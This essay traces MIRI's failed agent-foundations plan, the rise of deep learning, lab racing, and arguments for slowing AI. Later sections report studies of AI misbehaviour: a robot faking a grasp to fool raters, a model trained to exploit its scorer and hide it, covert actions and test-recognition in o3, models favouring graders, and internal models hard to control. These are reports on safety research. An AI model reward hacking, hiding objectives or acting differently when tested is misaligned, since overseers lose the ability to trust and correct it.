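MIRI had hoped that people would assemble the first powerful AI from parts they understood. Instead, the leading companies trained ever larger neural networks whose inner workings nobody understood in much detail. MIRI's plan was therefore failing while governance researchers were working out what a careful AI builder would need from politics.

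### What the plan required

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that no amount of testing would be enough for a superintelligent AI. Its builders would also need a precise statement of the problem it was meant to solve and an explanation of why the machine would solve it. They described an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by varying the most successful ones, had to produce an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution, and a superintelligent AI might find much stranger ones.

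MIRI wanted a theory of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon had given for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that works backwards through the tree of all possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can understand their practical shortcuts as approximations of that search.

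Self-improvement made the standard stricter. In MIRI's 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, Yudkowsky explained that an AI can notice a false belief because its predictions fail, but has no similar way to notice that its goals have changed. If an AI rewrites itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals each time, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. He therefore wanted something like a mathematical proof when the AI approves a change to itself, even if it reasoned about the outside world in probabilities.

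In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many hours as the rest of the AI. By 2013 he expected a tenth of the work to go into getting the AI's basic goal right, and nine-tenths into building the rest of the AI so that the goal survived. On this view safety was a property of the entire design, so a safety team could not easily add it to somebody else's machine.

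### Why a machine cannot simply trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The researchers soon encountered a problem in mathematical logic.

Imagine an AI that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, because if it could work them all out in advance, the successor would not be smarter. So it needs a general argument:

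1. The successor will do something only if it has proved in *T* that doing so is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The first AI cannot prove the second step, even though the step looks harmless because the AI already relies on *T* for its own decisions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955. For any statement *P*, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* can prove *P*.

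This means that *T* can prove "if *T* proves a statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. If it could do so for every statement, it could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1. An AI using such a system could prove that any action was safe, including a fatal one.

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Let *S* be the sentence "If *T* proves *S*, then *P*". Gödel had shown how to write sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Now assume that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". *T* can then reason as follows:

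1. If *T* proves *S*, then *T* also proves that it proves *S*. Those two facts together give a proof of *P*.
2. If *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true, by the assumption.
3. So if *T* proves *S*, then *P* is true. But that is just the sentence *S*, so *T* has now proved *S*.
4. Since *T* proves *S*, step 3 gives *P*.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If the first AI uses *T* plus the assumption that *T* is reliable, it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. But that successor can approve only an AI with a still weaker system. An AI that started with a hundred such assumptions could have a hundred generations of successors, each meant to be smarter than the last but able to prove less.

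Other solutions let agents trust their successors too easily. An agent whose job is to press a button once could leave it to its successor, because the successor will make sure somebody presses it. If every successor did the same, nobody would ever press the button. *Vingean Reflection*, a later survey of open problems, describes designs that avoid both this paradox and Löb's, though researchers did not consider them definitive.

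The obstacle never proved safe self-improvement impossible. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketched some basic results about this twelve years later, but by then the most capable AIs were of a kind that this mathematics did not describe.

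### Trained rather than specified

In deep learning, engineers choose the general shape of a neural network, a large body of data and a way of scoring the network's output. Gradient descent then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the score. The finished system has no written rule for deciding what to do. It may act as if it has goals, but nobody wrote them down, and they may not match the score. Yudkowsky often compared this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

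A proof that an AI will keep its goal as it improves has to start by stating the goal, and nobody can state a trained network's goal. AIs also don't improve the way MIRI had pictured. Companies train each new model, with older models helping to write code and prepare data. Whether one generation can pass bad goals to the next still matters a great deal, but Löb's theorem is not why this is hard to rule out.

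MIRI's leaders had seen this possibility. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought a safe AI would need a very different architecture. Yudkowsky was willing to put a well-understood statistical vision system inside a Friendly AI, but he worried much more about a machine that tried out many policies, kept whichever worked best and let those control how it changed itself. He guessed that "an additional 50 years of research" might get something useful out of such a machine, and added that it scared him. Reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train their most capable models, also works by strengthening whatever has succeeded so far.

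Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that formal proof was the right approach for such a complex system, and wanted to rely more on statistical evidence. Yudkowsky replied that a thousand successful trials are strong evidence about the next one only if it resembles the others, and that becoming superintelligent would change the AI's situation in ways nobody had tested. He was right about this, and companies still have no good answer to it. But Steinhardt and Amodei were right about which methods would be available, and a standard of proof that no real system can meet doesn't help anyone choose between two real systems.

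### Scale and the small team

The plan also depended on a small group being able to reach powerful AI first, which was plausible if the main thing missing was insight. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, reported that, over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in computing power cut a standard measure of a language model's error by about a tenth. A company could therefore make fairly predictable progress by buying more computing power, without a new theory of intelligence.

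Deep learning was expensive. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the institute expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. Sam Altman later said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. Better algorithms still mattered because they got more from the same chips. But an algorithm that made a small team's hardware ten times as effective would leave it far behind a company with a thousand times as much hardware, especially once the company learned the same idea.

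*Creating Friendly AI* contains a model that predicted much of this. In Yudkowsky's model, the intelligence needed to create AI was far above human level in 2001 but slowly fell as computers improved. The project with the most able researchers would create AI once the requirement fell to their level. The intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness stayed constant throughout.

Yudkowsky thought that as computing power grew, the brilliance of the leading researchers would protect humanity less and less. With "supersaturated" computing power, directed evolution would work at least as well as intelligent design. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would win.

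Like evolution, gradient descent searches for a design that works instead of starting from one that somebody understands. The hardware is also well beyond the book's threshold of a thousand times the power of a human brain in a single machine. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which can perform about 10²⁰ operations per second. That is equivalent to 100,000 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, and to a thousand at the top of his range.

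Yudkowsky expected abundant computing power to let "any good hacker" build an AI, but the deep learning methods that took the place of insight needed so much hardware that only rich companies and governments could use them at the frontier. He had considered the possibility that differences in funding would matter more than differences in intelligence, and wrote that safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Funding did come to matter more, but researchers had no workable theory to accept.

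### MIRI looks for another foundation

MIRI tried to adapt. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight research areas for making learning systems safer as they became more intelligent. These areas covered how to specify the right objective and how to avoid serious harm when the objective was slightly wrong.

The following year, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced a more ambitious plan to explore new research directions while continuing MIRI's work on agent foundations. MIRI's leaders hoped to find a practical way to build AI that did not depend on gradient descent and whose thinking its builders could understand. Success might have rescued the original plan by giving safety researchers their own route to powerful AI.

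In December 2020, Soares announced that MIRI's research project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. They gave it up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff left, and others tried to save parts of the research.

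Because MIRI kept most of this work private, outsiders cannot easily tell how close it came to succeeding or whether another team would have done better. The episode is good evidence that one well-funded group, strongly motivated to find an alternative to deep learning, did not find one in about three years, but it is weaker evidence that no alternative exists. An employee quoted in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* wrote that a research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, was "absolutely the right bet" but produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought highly of the older agent foundations work, whose ideas had spread among people who study agency.

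MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other people's research. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim", and saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced, in a post that was only partly an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new aim was to help humanity "die with dignity". That June he published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. One was that researchers would have to align a dangerously powerful AI on the first real attempt. Another was that training a network on even a very exact score does not make that score its goal.

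The time available also seemed to be shrinking. In 2013 Yudkowsky had spoken of a dangerous project thirty years away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years off. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. The respondents were a few colleagues with similar outlooks, so the poll is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, but it helps explain why MIRI made policy its first priority that year. If a machine shaped by trial and error needs fifty more years of safety research and arrives in nine, the research will not be ready.

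### The case for aligning ordinary machine learning

Paul Christiano, who knew the older programme well from working on the Löb obstacle at MIRI's workshops, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the rise of deep learning. In November 2016 he argued that researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with roughly existing methods and without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He thought it would be bad news if people built it without first learning a lot more about alignment, and that building it would not necessarily teach them.

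He didn't think alignment was nearly solved. Researchers could already write code that might, with enough computing power, become superhuman at getting a reward, but they had no code for making it pursue what people value. He imagined an automated company that learned to maximise its profits. While it was weak, its shareholders and the law could control it, and it might do a lot of good. Once it was stronger than either, it could still be pursuing profit, but by extorting people and manipulating governments.

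But deep learning did let safety researchers start work immediately. Christiano answered the objection that too many details were still unknown by putting a limit on how much this could slow research. If researchers bet on the most likely version of an unknown detail, and that version has probability *p*, knowing the truth in advance would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. With a 25% guess, that is a factor of four. This loss of efficiency is temporary and doesn't justify waiting.

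He knew that some people at MIRI thought aligning such systems was probably impossible. He replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem, because that requires ruling out every method anyone might think of. He also thought the research was worth doing even if it failed. If somebody found strong evidence that aligning such systems was impossible, the world would need to know, because the only remaining protection would be an agreement not to build them.

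Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reached a similar judgement in 2017. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, of the kind MIRI was seeking, had helped anyone fix or design a real AI. He gave the work about a 10% chance of being very helpful, after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary. He was more hopeful about training AIs to reason in ways that people had demonstrated or approved.

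Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of this method the same year. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for. Companies later used the same technique to turn raw language models into helpful assistants.

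The experiments also showed how the method can go wrong. One robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Yudkowsky had warned in 2013 that an AI that learned what people approve of would also learn "all the ways you fool humans". His objection was sound, but researchers could now study the failure in a laboratory and look for remedies.

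By 2025 companies were doing this with much more capable systems. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its internal numbers or training data, did not. This means that people can sometimes discover a goal that nobody wrote down, though it falls short of a proof about an AI's goals.

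In September of that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training the model o3 to consider a set of rules against deception before it acted. In their tests, it took covert actions in 0.4% of cases, down from 13% before the training. The trained model also became more likely to recognise a test as a test, which may explain part of the improvement. In 2026 the two organisations found that models increasingly favoured whatever was grading them, the same weakness that the robot's hand had shown in a harmless form.

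Together, these results support Christiano's claim that people can do useful alignment research on ordinary machine learning. They do not show that the research will succeed in time. Almost all of it also concerns systems that people can still correct after a mistake, while Yudkowsky worried mainly about systems that people could no longer correct.

Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in language models and software verification makes it worth reconsidering programs that modify themselves, provided each modification comes with a proof that it preserves some required property. MIRI wanted something close to this in 2013, and AI systems can now write many of the proofs. But the approach applies only to properties that somebody can state exactly, such as a program never reading a certain file, and nobody can yet state "this network wants what we want" that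 precisely.

### Shane Legg's objection

The idea of building a safe AI first outlasted the hope of proving it safe. It persisted in companies, for a reason that Shane Legg had given Yudkowsky in 2008. Legg was then an AI researcher and co-founded DeepMind two years later. In the comments on a blog post by Yudkowsky, he summarised Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AI. He thought this was risky, partly because anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably overlook something important. He also expected the solution to take longer to find than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a group that waited for it would not be first, and its work would probably not affect the outcome.

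Yudkowsky answered that safety was not a separate module, and that Friendly AI research was AI research that excluded unstable designs. Legg accepted this but said it didn't change his point, because it meant that a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. He concluded that if he was right, the group's work was unlikely to matter, while somebody else's conclusion was "then we're all doomed."

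Legg's own rule was to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible. He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one whose makers had never considered safety. Another commenter concluded that a careful team should keep working on safety until the last moment it could start building and still beat its rivals.

The blogger Vladimir Nesov objected that building AI sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. He is right if the careful team's AI would be as deadly as anyone else's. If it would be even somewhat safer, Legg's rule makes sense, but the team has to know how far behind its rivals are. In practice each team has to guess, and because coming second seems fatal, each has a reason to overestimate its rivals' progress. A team that does so will stop its safety research too early.

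### A leading laboratory run by worried people

OpenAI began with the same argument. In a May 2015 email that became public years later in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter added that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough.

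Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company explained its reasoning, arguing that the most serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers needed access to the best ones. It did not know how hard alignment would be. If it was fairly easy, Anthropic could help to spread good methods. If it was practically impossible, the company's job would be to collect evidence and warn the world, so that everyone could work on preventing dangerous AI. This closely resembles Christiano's argument for doing research that might fail, except that a company was now making it about products it intended to sell.

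Like Yudkowsky, the companies wanted the right people to build AI first, but they dropped his main condition, that the builders know the AI was safe before building it. They expected to learn how to make AI safe by building it in stages. That is reasonable if the dangers grow gradually and early failures are survivable, but it is a gamble if the first serious failure comes from a system that people can't switch off.

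Critics argue that each new safety-minded company makes the race worse. OpenAI was founded out of worry about Google, and Anthropic out of worry about OpenAI, and both had to build impressive models to attract investors. Anthropic at first tried to avoid adding to the race. It had a version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to respond. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model that it said beat its rivals on most common tests.

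A rough calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% if the worried people stay out. If they join in, everybody hurries, and the risk becomes 70% if a careless company gets there first but 40% if the worried people do. With a chance *q* of being first, their company makes the world safer only if

40*q* + 70(1 − *q*) < 60, or equivalently *q* > 1/3.

If joining didn't change the others' speed, any chance of winning would justify it. If the worried company's AI would carry a 55% risk instead of 40%, the company would need a two-thirds chance of being first. The figures are invented, but they show that a well-intentioned company must also be much safer than its rivals, likely to beat them, or able to make them safer.

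Defenders rely heavily on that last possibility. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Defenders can also say that Google, which invented the transformer, would have built large models anyway. Both points have some force, but copying a rival's safety policy is much easier than giving up a lead, and a company can rewrite its policy when it becomes inconvenient. We can't know how the decade would have gone without OpenAI, but ChatGPT did visibly speed up its competitors.

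Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the strategy is working. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models far beyond anything on sale, which had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the report.

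The sources are anonymous, nobody has counted how many employees agree with them, and some insiders think the problem is fixable. But the sources can see the models, and most of them presumably joined because they found the case for building AI carefully at least tolerable. They also doubt whether the researchers can control what they have made, and that control was supposed to justify the rest of the plan.

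*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options staff are debating: keeping future frontier models inside the company, selling narrower products with limited access, and no longer training more powerful models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. But a company that stops training more powerful models gives up its position at the frontier, which was its reason for building them, and its rivals can carry on.

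## The case for slowing AI down, and the change of mind of 2022 to 2024

If one company stops training stronger models, its rivals overtake it unless they stop too. Until late 2022, most people in the AI safety community took this as a reason not to ask anybody to stop. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a small research project, thought they had barely examined the question. She published an essay on it three weeks after ChatGPT's release. About a year later MIRI, which had housed her project, announced that it was seeking an international halt.

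### Grace's complaint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) told the history of the field as a short dialogue. Some people fear that AI might kill everyone, so they set out to design a perfectly good, godlike AI to prevent it. When their friends say this sounds ambitious, they agree but think they are clever enough to try. Fifteen years later they give up. Their friends then suggest stopping people from building the dangerous AI, and they answer that they "aren't delusional", because this would mean coordinating a lot of people.

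Grace objected that people let political obstacles discourage them more easily than technical ones. If they had treated technical obstacles the same way, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed in 2005 that alignment was hard and given up.

This is close to how MIRI later described itself. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious that it had long placed much more hope in a technical way of stopping dangerous projects, despite how little progress anyone had made. But Yudkowsky had an argument for the double standard. He had written in 2007 that a research project needs talent and money in one place, while stopping a technology tends to take everybody. The weakness of that argument is that it is based on how many people a plan needs, with little attention to whether they can do the job.

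Grace used "slowing AI" to mean reducing progress in general, moving effort away from the most dangerous work, or halting some kinds of system until people had good reason to think them safe. She acknowledged that the community discussed versions of this under other names, such as differential technological development, but she found nobody openly trying to slow AI at the time. She was describing her own circle, and she warned that people in Washington might be different. But the governance papers of 2015 to 2020 support her account, since hardly any proposed a slowdown.

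She had collected the reasons people gave her against slowing AI down. Some said that a delay would only postpone everyone's death by a few years, or that persuading enough people was hopeless. Others thought advanced AI would reduce other dangers, or that fast progress now would make later progress smoother. She also noticed motives that people might be less willing to defend. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing could die waiting if it is delayed. People who love technology hate to look like Luddites, and many find building a mind fascinating. Campaigning against somebody else's work feels hostile, and the phrase "slow down AI" made some people think of sabotage rather than lobbying.

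Grace also suspected that people had a bad habit of treating any force above zero as overwhelming, so that they dismissed rules that failed to stop every project and delays that could not last forever. Yudkowsky's 2001 demand for a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI is a good example.

She also had an answer to his old fear of foolish legislators. She argued that rules written by ignorant legislators slow things down very well, because obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. That answers much of the 2001 case, but only for anyone who wants to slow AI in general. A clumsy law could also hold up safety research, or restrain careful companies while military projects continue.

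Grace's weakest replies are about the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that computers would keep getting faster during a ban, so AI would arrive more suddenly when it came. Grace listed a similar worry, said she knew of no decisive analysis, and guessed that the effect could go either way.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies, contrary to many people's assumption in these arguments that somebody will always build them. Her examples included human cloning, genetically modified food, nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Valuable technologies can also be delayed without anyone objecting to them. Alexander Fleming noticed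 in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

The vaccine case shows that safety rules can hold back something valuable for decades, and that this can be a terrible mistake. Vinge thought no government could risk holding back on AI, mainly because of the military advantage it would offer, but most of the other examples offer little such advantage. Human genetic engineering is a better precedent. Grace pointed out that countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

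But the babies had already been born. Yudkowsky had said in 2001 that a society can give up cloning by keeping it rare, but that even one superhuman AI would be too many. Grace's examples show that people can delay a technology for a long time, which was all she claimed, but not that anyone can prevent every instance of it.

She also thought a slowdown could begin without a world treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and people who admire Victorian clothes don't wear them to work because it would look odd. If building a powerful AI would kill the builder, accurate information about the danger might prevent much of the work that a treaty would ban. Researchers could also agree in advance when to pause, regulators could limit the supply of chips, and journals could record who had made a discovery without publishing the details. Physicists did something like this around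 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. They sent papers to journals to establish who had been first, and asked the editors to delay publication.

The people building AI expect to benefit from it. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. That is an appalling risk to impose on everyone else, but someone who expects a 90% chance of wealth and glory may still want to take it.

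### Alexander's objections

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, why the AI safety community did not fight the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as parts of one happy movement whose members went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, and that readers of his posts on the subject asked him about this arrangement more than anything else.

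His main worry was losing a race. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those that responded to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Using made-up dates, he asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that a thirty-year delay might let alignment research advance so far that even sceptics would use it.

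He also thought coordination would be very hard, since American rules do not bind China. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment. He conceded the point, writing "Okay, fine, you win this one". Grace made it her central point four months later.

The remaining objection was that an open fight with the companies could alienate allies. The companies employed safety teams, gave them access to the newest models and listened to proposals for common rules. A fight could end this cooperation and turn students and academics against safety research. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Alexander was more open to laws that the companies would welcome, such as one allowing only three big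 firms to work on human-level AI, slowly and carefully.

Grace did not see campaigning for caution as a betrayal, because AI researchers do not want to destroy the world and many of them take the risk seriously. She wrote that the companies might punish safety advocates for speaking up, but that fear of punishment is different from a duty to cooperate. Billions of other people also have a stake in the outcome and could speak up without losing friends at OpenAI. She also argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

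She did not find people hard to persuade. She had talked about the danger with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, who turned out to be worried already. She guessed that convincing the ten most important heads of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence.

She replied to the argument about the race that it matters little who switches on a machine nobody can control. This is right if the careful companies have no workable safety method, but not if they have a partial one that a careless company would not bother to use. The size of the lead matters too. Alexander imagined gaps of four and eight years, whereas MIRI researchers have since put China's lag at around six months. A lead that short disappears quickly if the leader pauses alone, but it also gives the leader very little time for safety work.

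Alexander later became less worried. By late 2025 he was arguing, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that the effect of safety concerns on the race was "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That is a good answer to people who oppose modest safety rules for fear of losing the race, though it would not apply to one country pausing for several years.

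### When racing pays

Grace used a small game to test whether AI is a race. In an ordinary arms race, two sides each decide whether to build weapons. A side that builds lowers its own payoff by 1, but if only one side builds, it takes 10 from the other. Each side therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

She then supposed that if anybody builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed and both sides lose 10. If both build and survive, neither can rob the other. The payoffs to one side are:

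- If neither side builds, it gets 0.
- If it builds alone, it pays 1, loses 10 with probability *p* and gains 10 otherwise, so it expects −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*.
- If it abstains while the other side builds, it loses 10 either way.
- If both build, it expects −1 − 10*p*.

With a 50% chance of destruction, this gives:

| | Other side abstains | Other side builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
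| **Abstain** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each side should therefore copy the other. More generally, if the other side abstains, building is better than abstaining only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, which means *p* < 0.45. If the other side builds, building is better only if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means *p* < 0.9. So each side should build whatever the other does if the risk is below 45%, copy the other if it is between 45% and 90%, and abstain whatever the other does if it is higher.

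Racing is bad for both sides even when the risk is below 45%. At a risk of 30%, each side expects to lose 4 if both build and to lose nothing if neither does. Both would gain from a treaty, but each would also gain by cheating on it, so it would need inspectors.

When the risk *p* is between 45% and 90%, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other. Building becomes the better choice if the chance that the other side is building exceeds 2 − 0.9/*p*. This threshold is 20% when the risk is 50%, 50% when the risk is 60%, and 80% when the risk is 75%. Two governments that would both prefer to stop may still need inspectors, because each has to know that the other has stopped.

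The sides may also disagree about *p*. A government that puts the risk at 20% will build whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 60% should then build too. One optimistic government can start a race that nobody else wants, so persuading people of the danger is part of the remedy.

Grace said that her numbers were invented. One of them strongly favours racing, because it makes losing to a rival exactly as bad as the end of the world. Suppose instead that the winner takes only 2 from the loser, while both sides still lose 10 if the world is destroyed. Each side should then always build if the risk is below about 8%, and never build if it is above 50%. Someone who thinks a foreign superintelligence would be disappointing but survivable has much less reason to race than someone who thinks it would be as bad as extinction.

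Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps its rival. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The other side still does best by putting everything into safety. This leaves it no chance of winning, but half of its safety work carries over and makes the rival's AI safer. The result depends on the rival using that work, which it might not. Grace concluded only that the best speed is sensitive to assumptions people had not checked.

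In a May 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared AI development to people crossing thin ice, where anyone who sprints may drown them all, and suggested that it might be "the exact opposite of a race". She returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) because people kept telling her that the companies were obviously racing. She agreed that they were, but argued that this does not show there is a prize to win, just as cities rushing to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do would not show that the horses contain treasure.

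### The race model of 2013

Nine years before Grace's essay, the Future of Humanity Institute had published a more mathematical treatment, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as in Grace's game.

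Suppose no team knows its own ability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. The chosen level of safety *s* is therefore *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

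If each team knows its own ability, the less able teams gamble more. If everybody knows everybody's ability, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
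| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues expected hostility between teams to increase the danger, and adding teams usually increases it too. They were surprised that information about the teams' capabilities also does harm. This finding is awkward for anyone who wants inspections or public reports on what each company's AI can do, because rivals can also use these to see how close they are.

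The teams in this model can choose how careful to be, but they can't decline to build. A team that takes full precautions runs no risk, so the model assumes that somebody already knows how to make an AI safe and only has to accept the delay. This is a mathematical version of technical solutionism, in which the role of politics is just to give engineers enough time to use their method. Grace's simple game has the opposite fault, because its players can abstain but no amount of care makes building safer.

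Neither model includes time, so waiting a year does not lower the risk in either, though lowering the risk is the usual reason for wanting to wait. Both also leave out everyone who isn't racing, such as a government that could change the payoffs by fining or imprisoning the builders. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge or agree to be more careful, but did not model how anyone would enforce such an agreement.

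### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. When the letter became public a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's page later showed more than 31,000 signatures.

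Like Grace, the organisers cited human cloning and genetic modification as technologies that society had already held back. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. They said in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover all AI research or products already on the market.

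The companies were supposed to use the six months to write common safety rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to do that for a system much more powerful than GPT-4, so meeting the standard literally would have required an indefinite halt. The leading companies did not pause, and Musk founded a new AI company the same year.

Grace was still unsure what a slowdown should look like. In an interview that year, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said she was thinking about whether slowing AI was good, and about the difference between delaying training runs and delaying releases. A company that delays only the release still has the powerful model on its own computers.

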